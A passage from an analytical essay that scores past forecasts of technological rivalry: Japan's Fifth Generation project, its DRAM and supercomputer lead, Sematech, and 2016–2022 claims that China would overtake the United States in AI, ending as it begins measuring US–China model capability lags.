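| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: Japan will largely meet its goals | It reached the target speed, but no machine conversed, translated or reasoned as planned | Mostly wrong |
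| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: knowledge engineering will dominate computing in the 1990s | Expert systems remained a specialised product | Wrong |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: America will fall behind without a coordinated effort | America made an effort and kept its lead in basic AI research | Probably wrong |
| McCarthy: the parallel logic machines will work | They did | Right |
| McCarthy: the shift to intelligent processing of knowledge is doubtful within ten years | It did not happen | Right |
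| DARPA: Japan is far behind | True of AI research, much less so of building computers | Mostly right |
| DARPA: Japan has chosen the wrong technical path | The machines had no market and logic programming did not spread | Right |

McCarthy's forecasts were the most accurate, and he had published them where anyone in Congress could read them. Joseph Weizenbaum's prediction that the hardware would be remarkable but not radically ahead of American designs also held up well.

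DARPA deserves less credit than its score suggests, because Robert Cooper described his opinion of Japan only after the outcome was known. His agency had also made some of the same mistakes, betting on unusual parallel computers and large expert systems, so its officials apparently saw the flaws in Japan's plan more easily than in their own.

### Whether the West caused the Japanese result

Strategic Computing, MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT could not have stopped engineers in Tokyo from building a machine that understood speech. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's defenders could therefore argue that the warning prompted a Western response that kept it from coming true, but not that this explains why Japan missed its goals. Nobody in the West could build the kind of machine the Japanese planners had described either, which suggests that the scientific problem was too hard for the time.

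If anything, foreigners helped ICOT. The National Science Foundation paid for Tick's stay there, and American government laboratories worked with ICOT on proteins and theorem proving. Researchers at the Australian National University helped with its work on open problems in algebra, which became its best result.

The West did affect sales of the machines, since American companies made most of the cheap workstations that overtook the PSI. But the alarm about Japan probably contributed little to the rise of the workstation. Although DARPA had paid for some of the early university research on RISC chips, that research began before the Tokyo conference, and companies competing with one another did most of the later work. Strategic Computing's extra money for the MOSIS chip-making service may have helped a little.

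The claim that America would fall behind is harder to judge, because American spending could have changed the outcome. The best evidence comes from Feigenbaum's own panel, which found the United States ahead in basic research, where it had also led before the alarm. Japan had been behind in applications of expert systems but caught up despite the American programmes.

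## Japanese chips and supercomputers, 1978–2004

While ICOT's engineers worked on machines that could reason, other Japanese engineers took the lead in memory chips. This lead was visible in sales figures, not just inferred from a government plan. Japanese companies also built several of the fastest computers of the 1990s, and in 2002 they built one that was five times as fast as any other. Americans who warned about these technologies were often right about Japan's position at the time, but their predictions were much less reliable.

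### How Japan took the memory market

The chips at issue were DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), which hold the data a computer is working on. Manufacturers brought out a new generation every two or three years, each storing four times as much as the last. American companies dominated the first two generations. A recession delayed their move to the next, the 16K chip, which appeared in 1976 and stored about 16,000 bits. The three leading makers also ran into production problems. By mid-1979 Japanese companies had about two-fifths of the 16K market.

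*Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) explains that Japanese companies won the next generation of chips with a conservative design. They scaled up a process they already knew, while American companies tried new designs and new processes at the same time and lost time fixing them. Japanese chip makers also belonged to large electronics groups that could pay for factories during a recession, when smaller American companies cut investment and laid off workers.

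| DRAM generation | 1K | 4K | 16K | 64K | 256K | 1M | 4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest American share | 95% | 83% | 59% | 29% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Highest Japanese share | 5% | 17% | 41% | 71% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

These figures leave out IBM and AT&T, which made chips for their own machines. Among American companies that sold chips to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron still made DRAMs in the United States after 1985, according to the National Research Council's *U.S.-Japan Strategic Alliances in the Semiconductor Industry* (1992).

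Japan's lead in chips of all kinds came later and was smaller. The next table uses revenues from Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989).

| Year | North American companies | Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 51% | 35% |
| 1982 | 51% | 35% |
| 1983 | 49% | 39% |
| 1984 | 48% | 40% |
| 1985 | 45% | 42% |
| 1986 | 42% | 46% |
| 1987 | 39% | 48% |
| 1988 | 37% | 51% |

Japan moved ahead in Dataquest's sales figures in 1986 partly because of the exchange rate. Dataquest converted Japanese sales into dollars at each year's rate, and the dollar fell from 238 yen in 1985 to 167 in 1986. Japanese sales rose by 40% in dollars that year but fell by about 2% in yen. However, a stronger yen could not have brought American companies back into DRAMs, the memory chips that were the real cause of the alarm.

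### The Pentagon's warning

In February 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, warned that the United States was losing its lead in chip technology. The task force, chaired by Norman Augustine, the president of the defence contractor Martin Marietta, had studied the subject for ten months and heard from about 50 expert witnesses.

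The task force argued that American forces relied on better technology to beat larger enemies, and that this technology depended on electronics, which depended on chips. It said companies learned to make the best chips by making huge numbers of them cheaply, and that only commercial customers bought that many, since the Pentagon accounted for less than a tenth of the market. American companies were losing those customers to Japan, and the task force warned that if this continued, American forces would depend on foreign technology for critical abilities "within the next decade".

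This warning was better than Feigenbaum and McCorduck's because it included a date, a mechanism and evidence from products already on sale. Cray Research, the leading American supercomputer maker, bought all its memory chips from Japan. One American missile contained 16 foreign components, and losing them could have stopped production for up to 18 months.

The task force also reported contrary evidence. Only about 3% of the chip types in ten Air Force space systems were foreign, and dependence on foreign parts was lower than many industry experts had expected. Counting IBM and AT&T, American companies still made 50% of the world's chips in 1986, compared with Japan's 39%. The task force called blaming foreign misbehaviour a "gross oversimplification", and noted that Japanese companies invested about 35% of their sales in plant and equipment, while American companies invested 20%.

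Much of the forecast rested on the idea that companies needed to make DRAMs to stay good at making other products. DRAMs were the hardest chips to make competitively, so engineers used them to work out methods for the rest. The task force thought production of processors, the chips that carry out a program's instructions, would very likely follow DRAM production abroad.

### Sematech

The task force's main proposal was a manufacturing institute that would learn to make a 64-megabit DRAM. The task force asked the Pentagon for about $200 million a year for five years. The chip makers' trade association was promoting a similar plan called Sematech, and 14 companies formed the consortium in 1987 and 1988. The Pentagon paid half of its $200 million annual budget. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) says the task force's report played an important role in the government's decision to fund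 Sematech.

The government's role was controversial. *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, accepted that dependence on foreign electronics was dangerous but objected to giving the military the central role in rescuing the industry. The Pentagon was a small customer with unusual needs, while the industry was losing ground in products for ordinary computers.

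Sematech set out to make the United States the world leader in chip manufacturing by 1993. It changed direction several times in its early years and increasingly worked on the equipment and materials that chip makers bought from other American companies. Federal funding ended in fiscal year 1996 by mutual agreement.

### Why the American industry recovered

Mehuron (1994) reports in *The Tide Turns in the Chip War* that the United States regained the lead in chip-making equipment sales in 1991 and in chip sales in 1992. The American share of chip sales in 1993 was about 15 percentage points higher than a 1987 government projection, and Japan's share was about 12.5 points lower than projected. Mehuron comments that straight-line projections have seldom been "so wildly inaccurate".

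Processors contributed most to the recovery. As personal computers spread, processor sales grew much faster than memory sales. By 1996 North American companies made 72% of the world's processors and related chips, and Japanese companies made 21%. Intel, which had stopped making DRAMs in the mid-1980s, made 43% by itself. Its chip revenue rose from $2.4 billion in 1988 to an estimated $22.7 billion in 1998, more than the next three companies combined.

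The task force's theory about DRAMs also proved wrong, because companies that made processors in large enough numbers could use them to improve their manufacturing methods. Langlois and Steinmueller argue that losing the DRAM market helped American companies by forcing them to concentrate on what they did best. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had called the American industry too "fragmented". A 1998 study summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu* concluded that this supposed weakness had helped the industry recover.

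South Korean competition explains much of Japan's fall but less of America's rise. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* reported that Japan's share of DRAM sales dropped from nearly 80% in 1987 to 57% in 1991, while Korea's rose from 3% to almost 19%. An engineer who left IBM to help Samsung make DRAMs said IBM had encouraged him because it wanted a rival to "break the Japanese monopoly". By 1996 three Korean companies had 36% of the market. They helped push down memory prices, which American computer makers welcomed.

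In the trade agreement of September 1986, Japan promised to stop selling chips abroad below a fair price and to buy more foreign ones. In April 1987 the Reagan administration decided that Japan was breaking the agreement and imposed tariffs on Japanese goods. But most American companies had already left the DRAM business, so the higher memory prices that followed mainly helped the companies still in it, including Korean ones. The promise to buy foreign chips helped American companies more. Motorola's chip sales in Japan rose from $113 million in 1986 to $497 million in 1991, though this was partly because its partnership with Toshiba gave it a way into the Japanese market.

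Sematech's effect is the hardest to measure. The share of American factories' chips that worked rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, while Japan's rose from 75% to 93%. Sematech may have contributed, but companies were also copying Japanese quality control on their own. Equipment sales began to recover before chips did, which fits Sematech's growing attention to equipment.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that joining Sematech slightly reduced a company's own research spending. They concluded that Sematech mostly saved members from duplicating work they would have done anyway. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, they gave more credit for the recovery to a cheaper dollar, the trade agreements and the declining importance of memory chips. Flamm and Wang found serious errors in Irwin and Klenow's analysis. Their own estimates also pointed to a small reduction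 in spending, but were too imprecise to settle the matter. They thought the best evidence of Sematech's value was that its members kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before. That suggests the companies found it useful, but also that they could have paid for it themselves.

The 1987 warning therefore did only a little to prevent what it predicted. It helped win public money for Sematech, which probably improved American factories somewhat. But neither Sematech nor the Pentagon created the demand for personal computers, and Intel had left the DRAM business before the task force reported.

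The prediction of dependence on foreign factories was more accurate than the prediction about Japan. American companies increasingly designed chips and hired Asian factories to make them. During the coronavirus pandemic, another task force worked on the Defense Science Board's *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority*, a report on the military's access to chips it could trust. The first task force was right that production was moving abroad, but it wrongly assumed that technological leadership had to move too.

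### Supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s

Supercomputers are the fastest machines of their time for scientific calculation. In the early 1980s two American companies, Cray Research and Control Data, dominated the market. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC then began selling supercomputers, and MITI started its separate high-speed computing project, which journalists often confused with the Fifth Generation. In *Fifth Generation Supercomputers*, Miller (1985) judged the new Japanese models "roughly equivalent" to American ones. Miller wrote that many experts thought Japan could overtake the American industry and dominate the most advanced part of the computer market in the 1990s.

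Little money was at stake in supercomputers. Miller expected sales of about 60 machines in 1985, worth $600 million, or around 1% of the computer business. Manufacturers considered two-thirds of the supercomputers they had built to be commercial failures. Supercomputers caused concern because of who used them. In 1982, government laboratories, some of which designed weapons, ran 25 of the 38 American-made supercomputers in the United States.

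Only three of the 38 were at universities. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation set up supercomputer centres for academic researchers, and Bell counted this programme as part of the response to Japan. The shortage at universities would have been a good reason to build the centres even if Japan had made no supercomputers. The network that connected them later became a backbone of the early internet.

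The forecast about speed came true for a while. A twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers began in 1993, and Japanese machines topped six of the first eight lists. The United States regained the lead in 1997 with a machine that the Energy Department had bought to simulate nuclear weapons, which it could no longer test.

Japan failed to win the American supercomputer market, but it hardly had a fair chance. In 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado chose an NEC supercomputer for its climate work. Cray complained that NEC was selling below cost, and in 1997 the American government set a duty of 454% on NEC's machines, so the center had to do without the one it wanted. The duty ended in 2001, after Cray agreed to sell NEC supercomputers itself.

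### The Earth Simulator

In March 2002 Japanese government agencies opened the Earth Simulator in Yokohama, a supercomputer that NEC had built for climate and earthquake research. It had 5,120 processors designed for scientific work. On the standard test used to rank supercomputers, which is to solve a very large set of equations, it performed 35.9 trillion calculations a second. The second-fastest machine, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, performed 7.2 trillion.

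The Earth Simulator did well on real work as well as on a standard test. It reached 26.6 trillion calculations a second on a simulation of the world's atmosphere, about 65% of its theoretical maximum. American supercomputers of the time mostly used large numbers of ordinary processors, and they often reached less than a tenth of their maximum on this kind of problem. Jack Dongarra, one of the people who compiled the ranking, called the Japanese machine "Computenik", after Sputnik.

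Japan's Earth Simulator kept first place for two and a half years. In November 2004 IBM's BlueGene/L, built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, overtook it by performing 70.7 trillion calculations a second.

Several American programmes followed. DARPA began one in 2002 to develop supercomputers that were faster on real problems and easier to program. The White House set up a task force on high-end computing in 2003. The Energy Department chose Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2004 to build a very fast computer for civilian science. Late that year, Congress authorised $165 million over three years for such work.

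But the machine that overtook the Earth Simulator came from IBM's Blue Gene project, not from these programmes. IBM had announced the project in 1999, and Livermore had joined in 2001, before the Earth Simulator was running. The alarm probably did more for civilian scientists, who had been getting less computing power than the weapons laboratories.

The wider losses that people feared did not follow. Japanese climate researchers had a real scientific advantage for about two years because they could run more detailed simulations than anyone else. But American companies still supplied most of the machines in the ranking, and NEC's custom processors remained a niche product. American computing also did not collapse when Japan returned to first place in 2011 and again in 2020.

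### Japanese buyers and Soviet spies

American officials restricted access to technology in the 1980s because they feared that Japanese companies would use American ideas to outsell American companies, and that the Soviet Union would use them to build weapons. Fear of the Soviet Union led to most of the controls on research.

In August 1982, the Pentagon had researchers withdraw about 100 papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego that Soviet scientists might attend. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that year that very little of the leakage to the Soviet Union came from universities. In September 1985, President Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-189, which kept the results of basic research unrestricted as far as possible and required the government to formally classify any it needed to keep secret. The directive cites the Eastern Bloc's acquisition of technology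 as the danger and does not mention Japan. Official policy on basic research was becoming more open four years into the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project.

Fear of Japan mostly affected business. In October 1986 Fujitsu agreed to buy 80% of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering California chip maker. The commerce and defence secretaries both opposed the sale, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company, so the secretaries can't have objected to foreign ownership in itself. An American rival bought Fairchild later that year.

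The dispute, and worries about Japan more generally, helped to produce the Exon-Florio amendment, part of the 1988 trade act, which let the president block a foreign takeover that threatened national security. George H. W. Bush was the first president to use it, in 1990, against a Chinese state company that had bought an aircraft parts maker in Seattle.

Sematech was just as wary, and turned NEC away in 1988 even though NEC had a chip factory in the United States. By 1995, when Japan was no longer ahead, Sematech was inviting foreign companies to join a project on larger silicon wafers.

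The clearest case of Americans excluding foreigners from a scientific meeting because of Japan was the government's July 1987 conference in Washington on the commercial uses of superconductors. These materials carry electricity without resistance, and researchers had just found some that did so at much higher temperatures than before. Reagan proposed there that federal laboratories be allowed to withhold commercially valuable results from people who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The secrecy was rather pointless, since a German and a Swiss physicist had made the original discovery in Zurich and scientists around the world were publishing on it.

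The two fears sometimes merged. The 1987 task force worried that the Soviet Union would find it easier to obtain chip technology as manufacturing moved overseas. That spring Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Toshiba was also one of Japan's biggest chip makers, so the scandal made it easy to treat a commercial rival as a security threat.

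Companies were less worried than politicians about sharing technology with Japanese firms. While politicians were arguing about Fairchild, Motorola was negotiating to give Toshiba its processor technology in stages as Motorola's sales in Japan grew. In return, Motorola got access to Toshiba's methods for making DRAMs. The National Research Council found that the political atmosphere had no direct effect on the talks.

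### Products instead of a plan

Anyone could buy a Japanese memory chip and test it. In the early 1980s, Japanese chips were probably defective between a tenth and half as often as American ones. The Earth Simulator and its rivals ran the same benchmark, and the results were public. The Fifth Generation project, however, was still only a plan when Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned about it.

Even with good measurements of the present, forecasters still had to decide which product would matter next. Bell had the relevant figures in 1985. A table in the written version of his talk showed American companies in the top three places for 16-bit processors, the type used in personal computers of the day. Yet he treated the American designs for these chips as the industry's only "solace" and saw every sign of a rapid decline.

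## Forecasts that China would lead, 2016–2022

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. In May 2017 a newer version won all three of its games against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan for AI with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, which Americans who thought China would overtake them could cite.

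### What the Chinese plan promised

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the plan on 20 July 2017. The table uses the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Year | Target for AI technology | Sales of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications" reach a "world-leading level" | over 400 billion yuan |
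| 2030 | China is "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan |

The State Council claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in research papers and patents. But it admitted that China was behind the developed countries overall, with too few leading researchers and no major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or advanced chips.

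Only the sales targets are easy to check, and they are weak evidence of who is ahead, because a country can sell a lot of second-rate software. China's industry ministry then issued a three-year plan with more concrete measures for 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

### Did AlphaGo alarm China?

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's success at Go China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google head Eric Schmidt retold the story in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 Belfer Center paper. They wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, reacted to the Go defeat by declaring that China had to lead in AI and setting the targets himself. Their source was Lee's book, not a Chinese government document.

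The dates support only part of this story. The State Council finished its text on 8 July 2017, six weeks after the Wuzhen match, which left very little time to write a national plan from nothing. The 2016 match left enough time, but the government already had a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy. Triolo and Goodrich also point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

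The plan's opening account of China's situation argues that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy and that China had to respond. It also gives domestic reasons, such as an ageing population, but does not mention Go. Foreign progress in general therefore served as a warning in China, much as the American translation demonstration of 1954 had in the Soviet Union. AlphaGo probably made officials and investors more willing to listen, but there is little evidence that it caused the plan.

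### How Schmidt's summary became a forecast

Schmidt discussed the plan at a Washington conference in November 2017. He was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on technology. "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said. "By 2025 they will be better than us." He predicted that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030.

Schmidt was summarising the Chinese plan in these lines, though people have often quoted them as his own prediction. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he immediately attributed them to the Chinese government. He gave his own forecast later, when asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue while China caught up very quickly, and that in five years the two would "possibly" be at the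 same level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

His summary also went further than the plan, which promised world-leading results in only some areas by 2025. Journalists and analysts then exaggerated it more. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the summary as his own forecast. A month later, and less than five months after the plan's release, the think tank that had held the conference published a commentary, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), which said China had announced that it "would lead the world in AI technology by 2025".

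Schmidt had some evidence besides the plan. He had seen China's top computer scientists at Wuzhen, and Chinese programmers were winning many of the top places in international coding contests. This was good evidence of talent, but not of how China's AI systems compared with America's.

Schmidt wanted more federal money for basic research, a national strategy and easier immigration for foreign computer scientists. He compared the moment to Sputnik and said he did not care whether Americans acted from fear or from a wish to lead. Fortune (2020) reported that he had invested in AI start-ups and still held a huge stake in Alphabet, and that he and some politicians appeared to be stoking fears of China to increase funding. He was open about his interest in immigration, telling the conference that he wanted Iran's best computer scientists to work for Google.

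That year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman privately told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's review, published in 2026, found no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, which such a project would need.

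### The argument from data

Lee based his case for China on its data and companies rather than on government targets. He argued that researchers had already made the main discoveries in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that AlphaGo used, so the advantage would pass to countries with plenty of data and companies that built products quickly. China had more internet users than any other country, and its entrepreneurs competed fiercely.

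Building on Lee's argument, Allison and Schmidt forecast that China would have the advantage if the next decade was "an era of implementation", but that another breakthrough as large as deep learning would favour the United States. They also disclosed that Lee's fund was one of the leading investors in Chinese AI start-ups, and that he had given Allison a tour of Beijing's technology district. Lee may well have invested because he believed his argument, but he also stood to gain if others believed it.

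The two authors went further than Lee on the overall balance between the countries, calling China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI. They expected the United States to keep "a narrow lead over the next five years" and China then to catch up and quickly pass it.

Some of their evidence was strong because it compared the performance of systems directly. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 international face recognition competition, and the Chinese company iFlytek regularly beat Google and Microsoft in speech system contests, even in English. These results fit the State Council's claim that China led in recognition.

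Much of the other evidence measured China's size. Allison and Schmidt compared 900 million Chinese users of WeChat Pay, a payment service, with 22 million American users of Apple Pay. Most Americans were happy with credit cards, so the gap is better evidence of how people pay than of who has better AI. China produced 1.3 million science and engineering graduates a year, compared with America's 300,000, but it also had about four times as many people, so the rates per person were nearly the same. The total still matters to companies that are hiring, but it does not show that China had a better way of training scientists.

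Their claim that four out of five Chinese students abroad now went home could also mislead. In July 2022, Belfield and Ruhl reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 85% of Chinese PhD students in the United States intended to stay after graduating, and did. Both figures can be right, because most students abroad are not taking doctorates. But doctoral students matter more for advanced AI research, and most of those in the United States were staying.

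"Full-spectrum" was plainly too strong, since Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to stay ahead in advanced chips and business software for the next decade. They also described the Chinese plan inconsistently. In the main text, they wrote that Xi's targets put China "on a path to dominance", but in a footnote they correctly gave the 2025 target as a world-leading level in some fields.

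Jason Matheny, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), disputed the data argument. He co-wrote a report which, according to CSET, concluded that people had greatly exaggerated China's advantages in AI and data. His main objection was that data is not "a general-purpose resource". A billion records of mobile payments, for example, may help a bank judge borrowers but are no use for training a drone to recognise a tank. Matheny rejected the data argument even though it could have helped him get the extra American research funding he wanted.

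### Inventing AI or spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputed the idea that China was good at implementation. In 2018 he had scored countries on their hardware, data, research and AI companies, giving China 17 points and the United States 33. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues more broadly that analysts pay too much attention to which countries produce new inventions and too little to how well countries spread them through their economies. His central claim, quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk, is that a rising power with strong innovation but weak diffusion is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest. Ding considers China one of these powers.

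One of his historical examples is the Soviet Union after the Second World War, which produced impressive science that often failed to reach ordinary factories. Soviet computing in the 1960s fits this pattern because it had good theory but few machines.

Lee and Ding were partly looking at different things. Lee saw phone apps reach hundreds of millions of people within a few years, while Ding asked whether a typical factory or hospital used new technology well. A country can be very good at spreading apps but poor at using new technology in its typical factories and hospitals. Economic growth depends more on the latter, so Ding's measure is better for forecasting economic power.

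Ding's argument is less useful for judging military threats, because a government can give its armed forces a new weapon even if most of the country's businesses still use old software. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) acknowledged that his argument had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend a strategy. Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman. The 15 members included Matheny and senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sold or hoped to sell computing services to the government.

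The commission published its final report in March 2021. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the report's main warning, that if the United States did not act it would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". This implied that America still led. The warning was more careful than Allison and Schmidt's "peer competitor", but also harder to test. It ran to about 2031 and applied only if the government did nothing, so after almost any new spending the commission's defenders could say that the warning had worked.

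### "It is already over"

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, went much further. "We have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years," he told the Financial Times, adding, "Right now, it's already a done deal; it is already over in my opinion." The story spread quickly, and DW's headline, *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021), overstated his former rank.

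Chaillan's evidence was mostly about the Pentagon. He said some government cyber defences were at "kindergarten level", complained that officers with no experience were running huge computing projects, and criticised Google's reluctance to work with the military. He had worked there for three years and knew these problems well. But he had no comparable knowledge of the Chinese armed forces, and a badly run organisation can still be ahead of its rival. According to Verdict, he was also the founder of a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies, which gave him a commercial interest.

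Chaillan backed away from his claim within days. After Raj Iyer, the US Army's chief information officer, said it was "absolutely not true" that China led in military AI, Chaillan called him incompetent and demanded his resignation, but also said, "I never said we lost the AI war." He insisted he had only warned that the United States would lose unless it woke up. The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* includes both versions. The revised claim is close to the commission's warning, and it got far less attention than the original.

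Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, had led the Pentagon's best-known AI project, Maven, and then its Joint AI Center. In a statement to a Senate forum, he "firmly" dismissed any notion that the United States had lost the AI race, and wrote that the Chinese military was having similar trouble getting AI into wide use (Shanahan 2023, *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*). He was partly defending his own record. But he also asked for a substantial increase in military AI funding, and claiming that China was ahead would have made that request easier.

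Shanahan proposed that intelligence agencies continuously compare American, Chinese and Russian AI, including how each country's armed forces were organising to use it. This would have addressed the main weakness in Chaillan's case, that he had examined only one side.

### Warnings about the warnings

Within months of Schmidt's speech, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the language of a race in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). They accepted that the language had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they worried that governments and companies that believed they were in a race might neglect safety and oversight, and that conflict would become more likely. They suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation.

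Unlike Ding's and Matheny's objections, this one applies even to accurate warnings that China was catching up. Any such warning could do harm if it led a laboratory to skip safety tests, and a false one could do so for no benefit. But the argument works only if changing the language would change behaviour, and companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry whatever anyone said about China.

Paul Scharre, who had interviewed Schmidt on stage in 2017, similarly argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that talk of an "AI arms race" misidentified the real risks and added new ones. Shanahan later wrote that exaggerated claims and ignorance of the other side's progress were increasing suspicion between the American and Chinese armed forces, and could lead both countries to rush untested systems into service. He recommended talks between the two countries' defence experts.

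In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl compared the supposed "AI gap" to earlier fears of a missile gap and a German atomic bomb. They argued that the United States and its allies still dominated chip production, influential research and talent. The comparison is a reminder that experts can exaggerate a rival's strength, but it doesn't prove they had done so again. The Soviet missile force of 1961 turned out to be tiny, whereas China in 2022 had thousands of capable AI researchers and several products as good as any in the world.

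### The claims due by 2021

| Claim | Position at the time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| China's plan: in step with the world's most advanced AI by 2020 | Among the leaders in face and speech recognition, behind in chips and basic research | Partly met |
| Schmidt's summary of the plan: China "caught up" by 2020 | Schmidt himself still gave America a narrow lead that August | Wrong overall |
| Allison and Schmidt, 2020: China is a "full-spectrum" peer | True of several applications, false of advanced chips | Overstated |
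| The commission, 2021: America still leads | America led in chips and in the largest advances of the period | Right |
| Chaillan, 2021: the contest is over | He withdrew the claim within days | Wrong |

One forecast about research was nearly right. Allison and Schmidt cited a projection by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that China would pass the United States in 2020 in its share of the most-cited 10% of AI papers. Stanford University's AI Index found that Chinese articles in AI journals overtook American ones in share of citations that year. But American conference papers still received many more citations than Chinese ones, and much of the most important AI research appears at conferences. China was catching up, so people who had dismissed it as an imitator were also wrong.

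OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was probably the AI system of 2020 that mattered most for later events, but it barely figured in this debate, which was mostly about face recognition, payments and consumer data. Schmidt's forecast that China would "possibly" be equal was for late 2022, and the claims about 2025 concern the period after ChatGPT.

### What Congress paid for

The commission wanted the government to double its non-military spending on AI research every year, from about $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The Trump administration had already planned to reach $2 billion by 2022, so only the later increases were new. Fortune reported in 2020 that Scharre's think tank, CNAS, was calling for $25 billion a year by 2025.

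Congress did not approve increases this large. In March 2022, a year after the commission reported, Congress raised funding for the National Science Foundation, a main funder of university AI research, by about 4% across all sciences. The commission also wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to grow about fivefold, to $8 billion a year by 2025. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's AI requests rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, which is large growth but less than half of what the commission wanted.

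Chips were the exception. On 9 August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, including $39 billion in subsidies for factories. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing. Companies that took the subsidies had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. Spread over five years, the $52.7 billion came to about a hundred times the Pentagon's yearly spending on Sematech in the 1980s, without adjusting for inflation.

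The commission had called for chip subsidies and wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. But members of Congress had introduced the chip bill in June 2020, and in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, Congress approved the subsidy scheme but did not fund it. A worldwide chip shortage then stopped production at American car factories and drew attention to how many of the most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Fear of China did a lot to get the law passed, but forecasts about AI were only one part of that fear, and Intel and other chip makers had lobbied hard for the subsidies.

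The law's science provisions were much closer to what Schmidt had asked for in 2017. They authorised large funding increases for the National Science Foundation and other research agencies over five years. But an authorisation only permits spending. Congress funded factories immediately, with the support of well-organised companies, and left most of the decision on research funding to later budgets.

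### Autonomous weapons

The commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders. It argued that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if engineers tested them properly and a human commander authorised their use. It also doubted that anyone could verify a ban and expected promises from Russia or China to be empty. At a public meeting in January 2021, Work went further, arguing that these weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers and that the country had a moral duty at least to explore the possibility.

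China was therefore one of several reasons for the commission's position, which was not new. A 2012 Pentagon directive had allowed the development of autonomous weapons but required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats were already opposing a ban when China published its AI plan. The commission did want a firm limit on nuclear weapons, and recommended that the United States state publicly that only people could authorise their use and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

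## The measured gap between American and Chinese AI, 2022–2026

In 2017, Eric Schmidt said that China might "possibly" be level with the United States in AI in five years. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, no Chinese company had anything comparable on the market. Researchers have since tested hundreds of American and Chinese models on the same questions, which makes claims about who is ahead much easier to check. They usually report the result as a capability lag, the time between one country's best model reaching a score and the other country's best model reaching it.

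### How to calculate a lag

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024. By then the lag had grown to 14 months.

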